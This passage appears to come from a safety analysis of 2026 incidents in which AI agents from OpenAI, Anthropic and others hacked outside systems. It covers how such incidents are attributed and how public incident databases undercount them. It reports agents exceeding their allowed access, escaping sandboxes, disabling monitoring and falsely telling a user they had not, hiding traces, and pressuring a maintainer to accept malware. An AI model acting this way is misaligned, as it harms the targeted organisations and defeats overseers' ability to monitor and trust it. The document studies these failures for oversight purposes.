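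METR's outside investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's handling of the incident, OpenAI's planned remedies and confirmation of the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. Outsiders therefore have good evidence of what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI's own account of how its staff responded to the warnings in May and June.

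The cause is also partly unknown. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, which suggests that training rewarded the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies would work.

### What the searches found

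After the breach, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records from its training and test runs, working backward a month at a time. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes how software narrows the records down in several passes before human investigators look at each remaining case. The search uses about 7,000 advanced processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

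The best-documented case is in Australia. On 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines got into a Medicare statistics portal without permission and opened public and non-public files. The portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI found the case on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian press report.

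Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* reports that 84 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI telling the government. OpenAI didn't detect the intrusion for the first 54 days, a delay that better monitoring could shorten. For the other 30, it knew about the intrusion but hadn't yet told the government, a delay that disclosure deadlines are meant to limit.

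By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without authorisation or affected a service's availability. It also sends notices in doubtful cases, so the number of actual intrusions is probably lower. The cases range from the use of exposed passwords to agents posting spam. OpenAI describes most of them as low-severity, according to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*. A month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of Hugging Face.

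Anthropic also searched its records, reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. This is among the few public figures that include a measure of exposure, though the runs varied in how much opportunity they gave a model to cause harm.

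Anthropic disclosed two more cases in October. On 9 October it reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam. On 23 October it disclosed a more worrying case from a summer test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. The model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people. A developer worried about losing control of its agents should give this one failed attempt more weight than a long list of spam posts.

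Several of the summer's disclosures also share a cause. Irregular, which tests models for developers, ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked other companies, and it linked the Meta case to a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar case, in which a misconfigured test had let OpenAI's models onto the internet. A count of four developers with rogue agents would therefore overstate the number of independent warnings, because some of the cases stem from a single contractor's mistake.

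### The "tens of thousands" of incidents

The largest reported figure comes from *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September (Mills, 2026). Mills wrote, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Other outlets repeated the figure.

An "incident" here is any case in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, in real use and in tests, some of which were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm.

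The number is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. Mills cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, in which the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Those attempts would be useful as a leading indicator, but a total that combines them with intrusions at real organisations doesn't show how often either happens.

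### Why the counts rose

OpenAI's earlier monitoring didn't cover every training and test run in which models used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Wider monitoring and the archive searches caught a larger share of incidents, so the count would have risen even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

The dates make this worse, because the public learns of an incident long after it happens.

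| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer announced or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model hacks three companies | May | Not given | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September, the day Australia's prime minister revealed it |
| OpenAI's agents obtain bushfire data from New South Wales | June | 29 September | 2 October |
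| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's model sends the false police tip | 18 July | Not given | 9 October |

The New South Wales dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relies on the Guardian. Every event disclosed in September for which the Associated Press gives a date happened in May or June, although September looked like the worst month of the year in the news.

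Sorting incidents by the date they happened helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 incidents every month and its monitoring catches 2. In September the company improves the monitoring, which then catches 10 a month. It also searches the records for June, July and August and finds half of the incidents it had missed.

| Month | Real incidents | Known incidents, by month they happened | Known incidents, by month of discovery |
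|---|---|---|---|
| May | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| June | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| July | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| August | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| September | 20 | 10 | 37 |

Incidents rise from 2 to 37 when counted by month of discovery. They still rise from 2 to 11 between May and June when counted by month of occurrence, but only because the search hasn't reached May. OpenAI is also searching backwards in time, so its earlier months will appear to have few incidents until it searches them.

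OpenAI was training more persistent agents in 2026, so the real rate of incidents may well have risen. To find out, a developer would have to use the same method to search equal-sized samples of runs from each month.

Some incidents also become public through journalists. Google disclosed its three hacks after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki to communicate only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company also argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised its own disclosure framework.

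A search of old records can also miss incidents if agents have altered the records. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring during routine coding work. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it hadn't, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Refinery gauges can also fail, but AI agents can disable the systems that monitor them, so a developer needs some records that its agents can't access.

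### The pauses, and whether a rule required them

OpenAI stopped or delayed work at least six times between July and September.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The ExploitGym test | Its agents' apparent role in the breach | No |
| 23–29 July | All work with the research model and its relatives | The breach | No |
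| Announced 18 August | Part of its training, for two weeks | The breach, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Possibly, because of the evidence about Astra |
| 20 September | One training run | An agent got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot | Probably |
| By 26 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | The 20 September run | No |
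| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Unclear |

Anthropic's six-week training delay doesn't belong on such a list, since by the company's account no safety incident prompted it.

The July shutdowns went beyond anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds are based on what a model can do. The August changes are harder to classify. A confirmed Critical rating could have required a halt, but the evidence about Astra was only preliminary, and OpenAI said the breach had also prompted the changes, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026).

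Only the single run on 20 September fits a written incident rule, OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that an alert is false, announced in August. Tom's Hardware reports that the alert came within 15 minutes of the agent's contact with the chatbot and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shut-off then failed, and engineers stopped the run by hand after about two and a half hours. If the rule covered this alert, OpenAI missed its limit by roughly two hours.

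The rule was still useful because it gave the company a standard to measure the failure against. OpenAI reviewed its procedures afterwards and, Mediafax reports, found other runs in which agents had reached outside services. Staff or software had sometimes read an alert as harmless because the agent's attempt to get information had failed. Travers warned about the same habit in chemical plants.

Even so, the rule covered only that run. OpenAI chose to extend the pause to all its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had better safeguards, but it didn't publish a test for that. It seems to have made the largest decisions case by case. In June, staff saw agents misusing an internal server and let the run continue. In September, one agent's contact with a chatbot led to a pause across the company. The September agent did less damage than the ones in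 June, but by then OpenAI knew what such behaviour could lead to.

This kind of judgement lets a company learn from events its rules didn't cover. But it also means outsiders can't predict whether the next incident will lead to a pause, and a company under commercial pressure might decide differently.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. By late October it was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. It also replayed the records of the July breach through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if someone had acted on it. The replay is an easy test, since OpenAI built the system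 after studying that attack. The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI required by November specify in writing when decisions are made but leave the outcome to the reviewers.

OpenAI could link its agents to the Hugging Face breach because the two companies compared their findings. The research lab Transluce had no matching findings when it reported failed attempts to break into a Canadian government archive, and it couldn't confidently say whose agents were responsible.

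## Failed intrusions at a Canadian archive, 2026: tracing an incident to a model

Library and Archives Canada keeps the country's historical records and lets anyone search them online. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, it received a series of automated requests for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and a few of the requests also probed the search page for security flaws. The probes apparently failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published the evidence through Transluce on 30 September in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They thought the requests came from AI agents that behaved like OpenAI's, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

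### What the traffic showed

The requests went through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches a page for a visitor and saves a copy. Transluce found 899 requests, 13 of which carried attack payloads (inputs designed to exploit flaws in a website).

The comparison with OpenAI is based on similar timing and three shared behaviors: using Arquivo.pt, collecting obscure information aggressively, and probing for vulnerabilities. Probing is weak evidence because ordinary hacking tools do it too. Fetching Canadian records through a Portuguese archive is much more unusual, so it is stronger evidence, though another developer's agents could have found the same method.

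Transluce had more evidence of the agents' origin in an incident at the US Department of Education. On 17 June, agents sent over 200,000 requests for school statistics and tried a basic SQL injection, in which a visitor puts database code into a query. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research. The match helps explain what the agents were doing, but it doesn't show whose they were, because any developer can use the test, which Google made. However, more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning "oai". Anyone could have added that tag, though an outsider had no obvious reason to. Transluce does not list such a tag among the similarities it gives for the Canadian requests.

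Timing can also connect incidents. An earlier Transluce report by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, described attempts to hack three other data providers and linked two of them to the OpenAI agents that had communicated through a wiki. Agents had sent thousands of similar requests through urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for malware, and the number of requests fell sharply on the same day as activity on the wiki. This is good evidence of a common operator, since unrelated agents are unlikely to stop together. Both Canadian dates fall within the wiki's active period of 24 May to 22 June, but that period is long enough for the overlap to be a coincidence.

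### OpenAI's response

Transluce notified the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security replied publicly the next day that it had no indication of a breach, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026).

OpenAI's statement is easy to misread as something close to an admission. The company said it was aware of reports that its models had tried to reach public information on Canadian government websites, was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka ajanlarının Kanada devlet sistemine sızma girişiminde bulunduğu açıklandı*, a Turkish report based on the Washington Post. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* instead says OpenAI acknowledged that it was aware its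 models had made the attempts. A timeline that the Associated Press published on 24 October still gave no firmer attribution.

### Four questions about responsibility

People who ask whether a model caused an incident may be asking any of four things:

- Which system acted?
- Who directed it?
- Would the harm have happened without it?
- How much did it add over other tools?

Investigators haven't established which system acted at the archive, but they have some idea of who directed the similar agents at the Department of Education. Someone had apparently given those agents a research question, and the agents turned to hacking on their own. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and intended the intrusions. The difference matters because banning accounts may stop a hostile user but doesn't stop agents that misbehave during their own developer's training runs.

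Even when the AI system is known, people can still dispute whether the harm would have happened without it. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had sent hundreds of thousands of requests to its platforms, and that these requests may have caused a large Wikidata outage in May. OpenAI replied that its investigation had not established any effect on Wikimedia's operations that month, according to the Russian press report *OpenAI отвергла причастность своих ИИ-агентов к сбою ресурсов Wikimedia* (72news.ru, 2026).

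An investigator needs the server's full traffic records as well as OpenAI's logs to settle this, because whether the server would have failed without the agents depends on how much other traffic it was receiving. Suppose a server fails above 1,000 requests a second, ordinary visitors send 900 and the agents send 150. The agents account for only 14% of the traffic, but the server would have kept running without them. If an unrelated program were also sending 150, the server would have failed even without the agents, though they sent as many requests as before.

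How much a model added depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) notes that free programs such as PentAGI now provide much of the supporting software behind the GTG-1002 attacks. A new model may add little compared with these programs, but a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses as the baseline for its capability thresholds. A developer should set its baseline before an incident so that it can't later choose whichever one gives the convenient answer.

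The attempts on the Canadian archive caused no known harm. *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Riehl, 2026) reports that, according to Canada's cyber agency, public government websites routinely receive such requests. The payloads were also rudimentary. The attempts are therefore very little evidence of what the agents *could* do. They are better evidence of what the agents were inclined to do, if their task was really just to look up old divorces. It would be reasonable to count them towards a trigger for unauthorised behaviour, but not towards one for cyber capability.

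### Who holds the evidence

Investigators can draw on five main kinds of evidence, and each runs into trouble in a different place.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Several models combined | Agent works through an intermediary | Open weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The developer, or a company hosting its model | Each company sees only its own part | May name the intermediary as the customer | The developer has none |
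| Account records | The developer, hosting companies and payment firms | Can connect the parts if companies compare them | May name a reseller, not its customers | At most, a record of a download |
| Network traces | The target and any service the traffic crosses | Don't separate the models' contributions | Lead first to the intermediary | Lead to a computer, not a model |
| Marks in output | Anyone who sees the output | One model may rewrite another's text | Often survive | The user can alter the model or its output |
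| Seized devices | Police, or researchers who recover an attacker's files | May show the whole sequence | May hold the instructions sent onwards | May hold the model itself |

Provider logs are usually the best evidence of which system acted, because they can connect a request to a particular model and its instructions. They may also include the agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, Transluce couldn't explain the purpose of a burst of strange queries just before the attack on the Department of Education. But the developer under suspicion controls the logs. Even the METR and Redwood investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to work on OpenAI's premises.

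Account records are most useful for identifying who directed the system. They are least useful when a developer's own agents act during training, because there is no customer to identify. Sophisticated techniques also used to help identify attackers, since only some groups were capable of them, but Anthropic now considers this clue unreliable because AI has improved every stage of hacking.

Network traces are easier for outsiders to obtain. The Canadian archive's servers presumably recorded the visits as coming from Arquivo.pt rather than from the agents using it, but Arquivo.pt also saved the requests, which preserved evidence of the attempts. Other intermediaries are less useful for tracing an attack. Mills reports that in the Hugging Face breach, the agents attacked from another company's sandbox, where a customer had left an opening that let anyone on the internet run code.

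Agents can also remove traces. The forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had used temporary email addresses and private urlquery accounts while collecting data from 55 websites, then deleted records or made them inaccessible. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm couldn't tell whether the agents meant to hide or were working around the limits of a test. Either way, outsiders lost access to the records, so a lack of public traces is poor evidence that a developer's agents were not involved.

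Marks in a model's output can lead investigators to incidents nobody has reported. When Reuters revealed the wiki in September, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search for the odd names the agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. He was sharing new sites within hours. A group he belongs to says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These marks become weaker evidence once they are public, because anyone can copy them. A developer could add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but a short database query has little room for one.

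Files recovered from an attacker can be the richest source of evidence, though some questions usually remain. The AI Incident Database's *Government agencies* page lists an intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry in which recovered logs showed an agent program called Hermes searching the network unattended, but the attacker remained unidentified. An agent program can often run on several models, so its name doesn't necessarily reveal which one was used. To seize a device, police must also find its owner in a country where they can act, which is unlikely for a state-backed group.

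### Mixed systems and open weights

Ground News' *Ai Is Already a Weapon* summarises a report of an attack on nine Mexican government agencies that involved both Claude and ChatGPT. In a case like this, one company might be asked to explain an error message and the other to tidy up some code. Neither request would look like part of an attack until someone put both companies' logs together in order.

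Open weights cause a more basic problem, because the developer has no logs to share. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that incident reporting should cover every company involved in deploying a model. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, run locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this demonstration even more concerning than the Hugging Face breach.

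The best evidence about such a worm would be on the infected machines. Investigators might find the model's files there and compare them with published ones, although an attacker could have retrained the model first. Even if the files matched exactly, the original developer couldn't stop the worm by banning an account or switching off a service. It could still, for example, withhold the weights of its next model, so a trigger for open-weight incidents has to govern future releases.

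Investigators also cannot rely on asking the agent. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained with reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to prevent this.

### Why a developer's own trigger needs stronger proof

A trigger can apply to one developer's model ("if OpenAI's agents attack an outside system, OpenAI pauses") or to all models with a given capability ("if any AI agent attacks an outside system while doing ordinary research, every developer of such agents checks its own").

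Suppose investigators of the Canadian attempts settled on these probabilities, which are invented:

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | 60% |
| Another developer's agents | 25% |
| A person or an ordinary scanning program | 15% |

If both triggers require 80% confidence, the class trigger goes off, because the chance that *some* developer's agents were responsible is 85%, but the OpenAI trigger does not. The probability that some member of a class was responsible is always at least as high as the probability that a particular member was.

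Mistakes also have different consequences. If OpenAI pauses because of another company's agents, it falls behind a competitor that is still using the faulty model. With a class trigger, no company is wrongly singled out, but careful developers are burdened because of careless ones. A class trigger therefore suits responses that take little effort, such as searching old records or repeating a test. Pausing one company's training or withdrawing its model requires evidence about that company.

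A class trigger also doesn't require an agreement between competitors, since a developer can promise to respond to other companies' incidents. Anthropic did something similar after the Hugging Face breach, when it searched its own test runs without waiting for anyone to trace an attack to Claude, and found three hacks.

### One incident, two models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also part of the UK AI Security Institute's test last summer, in which Mythos 5 pressed a real software maintainer to accept malware. According to OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters for cyber misuse. CyberScoop reports that two models took a combined 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. One model sometimes left public notes for the other.

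Suppose a trigger goes off when more than 5% of runs include a malicious action. The combined rate is 8.2%, so a class trigger goes off without further investigation. Whether each developer's trigger goes off depends on how the ten runs divide between the models. The table assumes that each model had 61 runs.

| Malicious runs, model A and model B | Rate for A | Rate for B | Developer that must act |
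|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 16.4% | 0% | A's |
| 7 and 3 | 11.5% | 4.9% | A's |
| 5 and 5 | 8.2% | 8.2% | Both |
| 0 and 10 | 0% | 16.4% | B's |

The combined figure shows that at least one model was over the limit, but not which one. The institute ran the test, so it can presumably work out each model's share from its records. It would still need a rule for the notes, because if A writes one and B acts on it, a simple count assigns the malicious action to B alone.

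A trigger based on what each model added is harder still to apply. Imagine that a criminal later uses both models for the same kind of attack, with these invented chances of success:

| Tools available | If the models can replace each other | If the attack needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 5% | 5% |
| A alone | 40% | 5% |
| B alone | 40% | 5% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |

If the models can replace each other, removing either A or B lowers the chance of success by only 5 points, from 45% to 40%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference, although together the models added 40 points. With a limit of 20 points, neither developer's trigger would go off, but a class trigger would. If the attack needs both models, removing either one lowers the chance by the full 40 points. Both developers' triggers then go off, and the models' separate contributions add up to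 twice the real increase.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what a model adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If the models can replace each other, A adds 35 points when first and 5 when second, for an average of 20. If the attack needs both, A adds nothing when first and 40 when second, which also averages 20. The shares add up to the total, but calculating them requires an estimate for every row of the table. An incident supplies only one outcome from the last row, so the other estimates have to come from controlled tests.

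A class trigger avoids dividing responsibility for an incident, but someone must collect incidents involving every developer's models, including models that leave no logs. The AI Incident Database tries to do this using public reports.

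## The AI Incident Database: what public counts leave out

The AI Incident Database is a free public archive of harm involving AI. Volunteers and editors compile it mostly from news reports, and by the end of July 2026 the editors had assigned numbers to 1,618 incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile a similar list, which had about 18,935 entries in mid-November. The two probably draw on much of the same news, but the OECD's list is more than ten times as long, partly because they count different things and group articles differently.

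### How an event becomes an entry

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' short account of one event. Several reports can belong to one incident. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counted 5,866 submissions to the database by spring 2026, and 123 named people had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what a hundred or so people read.

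Editors then apply five tests, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. There must be a specific event and an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped cause the event, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Someone or something must have suffered harm or nearly suffered it, and at least one source must support the essential facts. The editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why so many of their titles contain the word "reportedly".

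A later article or lawsuit about the same event is added to the existing incident. A separate event normally gets its own number, but editors may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, or give separate numbers to the campaign and a notable event within it. These choices greatly affect the count. Incident 1329 covers all the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok in a surge that *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) estimates peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Fake videos and images from Kosovo, by contrast, have at least 15 incident numbers.

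The OECD's process is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those related to AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. An event that led to harm is an "incident", and one that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them. The software collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

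| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Documents that contributors submit | News that software retrieves daily |
| Who or what classifies them | Editors | Language models |
| Harm that might happen | Filed separately as an "issue" | Included as a "hazard" |
| Coverage months later | Joins the existing incident | May become a new entry |

The "hazard" category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is very broad. In November 2026, it included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Neither would qualify as an incident in the AI Incident Database.

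### What the rising totals measure

Both lists are growing. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's list had 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards) when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in spring 2026, and it has since grown by about 30%. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

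Part of the growth in reported incidents reflects greater media attention, as TIME noted of the AI Incident Database. The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall without AI becoming safer, for example if newspapers run more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

The number of incidents that editors add each quarter is even harder to interpret. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers incidents 1153 to 1253, and his next roundup, from February 2026, continues to 1361. His roundup for May to July 2026 begins at 1471, which leaves 109 incident numbers for the quarter in between.

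| Quarter | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

At least 15 of the last quarter's 148 incidents come from Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around the election and worked backwards through the local press. Without those 15, the increase over the previous quarter would shrink from 39 to 24. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, five years earlier. Editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years change too, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

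Most of these incidents have little to do with the catastrophes that frontier developers worry about. Atherton puts 27 of the 148 under scams and impersonation, the largest group, and only 11 under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The total would rise more if deepfake scams doubled than if cases of agents breaking into other people's computers doubled. The injury rate at Texas City was likewise made up mostly of accidents that had little to do with the risk of an explosion.

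### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass through before it appears in a public database.

| Stage | How an incident drops out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody notices it | An agent enters a government portal, and its developer's monitoring misses it |
| Attribution | Nobody realises that AI was involved | A woman never learns that a model rejected her loan application |
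| Recording | No record survives | An agent deletes its traces |
| Reporting | The people who know stay silent | A company keeps a failed attack to itself |
| Capture | The press ignores it, or no contributor sees the article | A local paper covers a fake video, but nobody submits the story |
| Scope | Editors reject it | A model tries to escape from its sandbox during a test |

The losses compound from stage to stage. If 70% of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, about 12% of all incidents would end up in the database. If only half got through each stage, fewer than 2% would.

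The incidents that matter most to a frontier developer may be lost mostly at the reporting stage. Gomez and colleagues note that the developer is often the only one who can see a dangerous event before it causes harm, and that it has the least incentive to report the event. Matias and Zhang add that there are no agreed standards for what an incident report should contain, so even willing companies may disclose very different things. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers can collect far more about their own systems. A company may also prefer not to look for incidents in its own systems.

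The omissions at the scope stage are deliberate. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to exclude errors that stay within testing, as well as demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. They count a "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that keeps moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. This rule would probably also exclude an agent that tried to delete a live database but was blocked by a built-in permission check. The rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it excludes many of the precursors that a safety engineer would most want to count.

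### Which harms go missing

Researchers broadly agree on the direction of the bias but have seldom measured its size. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public collections. It notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. It also found no child's own account, since every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. The researchers didn't record countries, so they couldn't measure the geographic bias they suspected.

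Atherton's search in Kosovo is closer to a measurement of what the database misses. One editor looking closely at one small country found at least 15 incidents, many of which had received little or no attention abroad. That number may not be typical, because he searched around an election in which he already knew fake videos had circulated. Similar searches in randomly selected countries would show how much the database misses outside the English-language press.

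Mengesha and colleagues provide the best evidence on type of harm. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, and compared the public record with an estimate based on OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
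| Individual cases left in the OECD entries after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |

The estimates suggest that harmful responses rose by about two-thirds in a year while the relevant conversations tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Judging by the OECD's raw entries alone, the problem would appear to have grown almost tenfold over the same period.

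The estimates in the millions are very rough. OpenAI measured its models on deliberately challenging conversations, and the researchers applied those results to all conversations about self-harm on every company's chatbot, so the estimated number of harmful responses is probably too high. Their calculation gave only a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the data couldn't determine the trend. Dividing one row by another wouldn't give a detection rate, because newspapers mostly report deaths and lawsuits, while the estimate counts bad responses. Even so, a news-based list clearly can't track this kind of harm.

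### When fewer incidents produce more reports

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If people always record 10% of incidents, a fall from 1,000 incidents to 800 appears as a fall from 100 reports to 80, which is the same 20% drop.

The argument fails if the detection rate changes. Suppose incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 while the detection rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Reports then rise from 100 to 160, so a 20% fall in incidents looks like a 60% rise. AI developers were in roughly this position in 2026, when they extended their monitoring and reviewed old logs.

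Dividing the 160 reports by the 20% detection rate gives the correct figure of 800 incidents, but this method requires knowing the detection rate fairly precisely. If the rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, the same reports are consistent with 640 to 1,067 incidents, and nobody can tell whether the number of incidents has fallen.

Public counts can also hide a real increase in incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. It says this underreporting probably outweighs the effect of greater public attention, but it can't show by how much.

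### Estimating what two lists both miss

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Suppose one list of incidents has 60 entries, another has 50, and 15 appear on both. The second list therefore includes 15 of the first list's 60, or a quarter. If it also includes a quarter of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of 200:

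estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different incidents, so about 105 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. Because only 15 incidents appear on both lists, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 130 to 260.

The estimate assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both lists rely on the same newspapers. Suppose 500 incidents happen and the press covers 200 of them. The first list includes 30% of the covered incidents, which is 60, and the second independently includes 25%, which is 50. On average, 15 will be on both, and the formula again gives 200. That matches the number of incidents the press covered but misses the other 300.

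Poor matching causes the opposite error. If a researcher misses 5 of the 15 matches because the lists describe the incidents differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. The OECD's duplicates would add to the error by making its list look longer than it is.

Combining the OECD's list with the AI Incident Database would therefore give, at best, an estimate of how many incidents the press covered. A developer could get a better estimate by comparing its own detections with reports from the organisations its agents or users had targeted. Even these sources aren't fully independent, because a noisy attack is easier for both sides to notice, so the estimate would still probably be too low.

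### Repairing the count

The most obvious fix is to publish exposure alongside incident counts. According to the AI Incident Database, airline deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and a raw count of deaths would hide much of that progress. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to compare safety using incident counts without a defensible measure of exposure, but outsiders seldom have one. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks, partly because attackers don't report how many attacks they attempt. A developer at least knows how many sessions its users ran.

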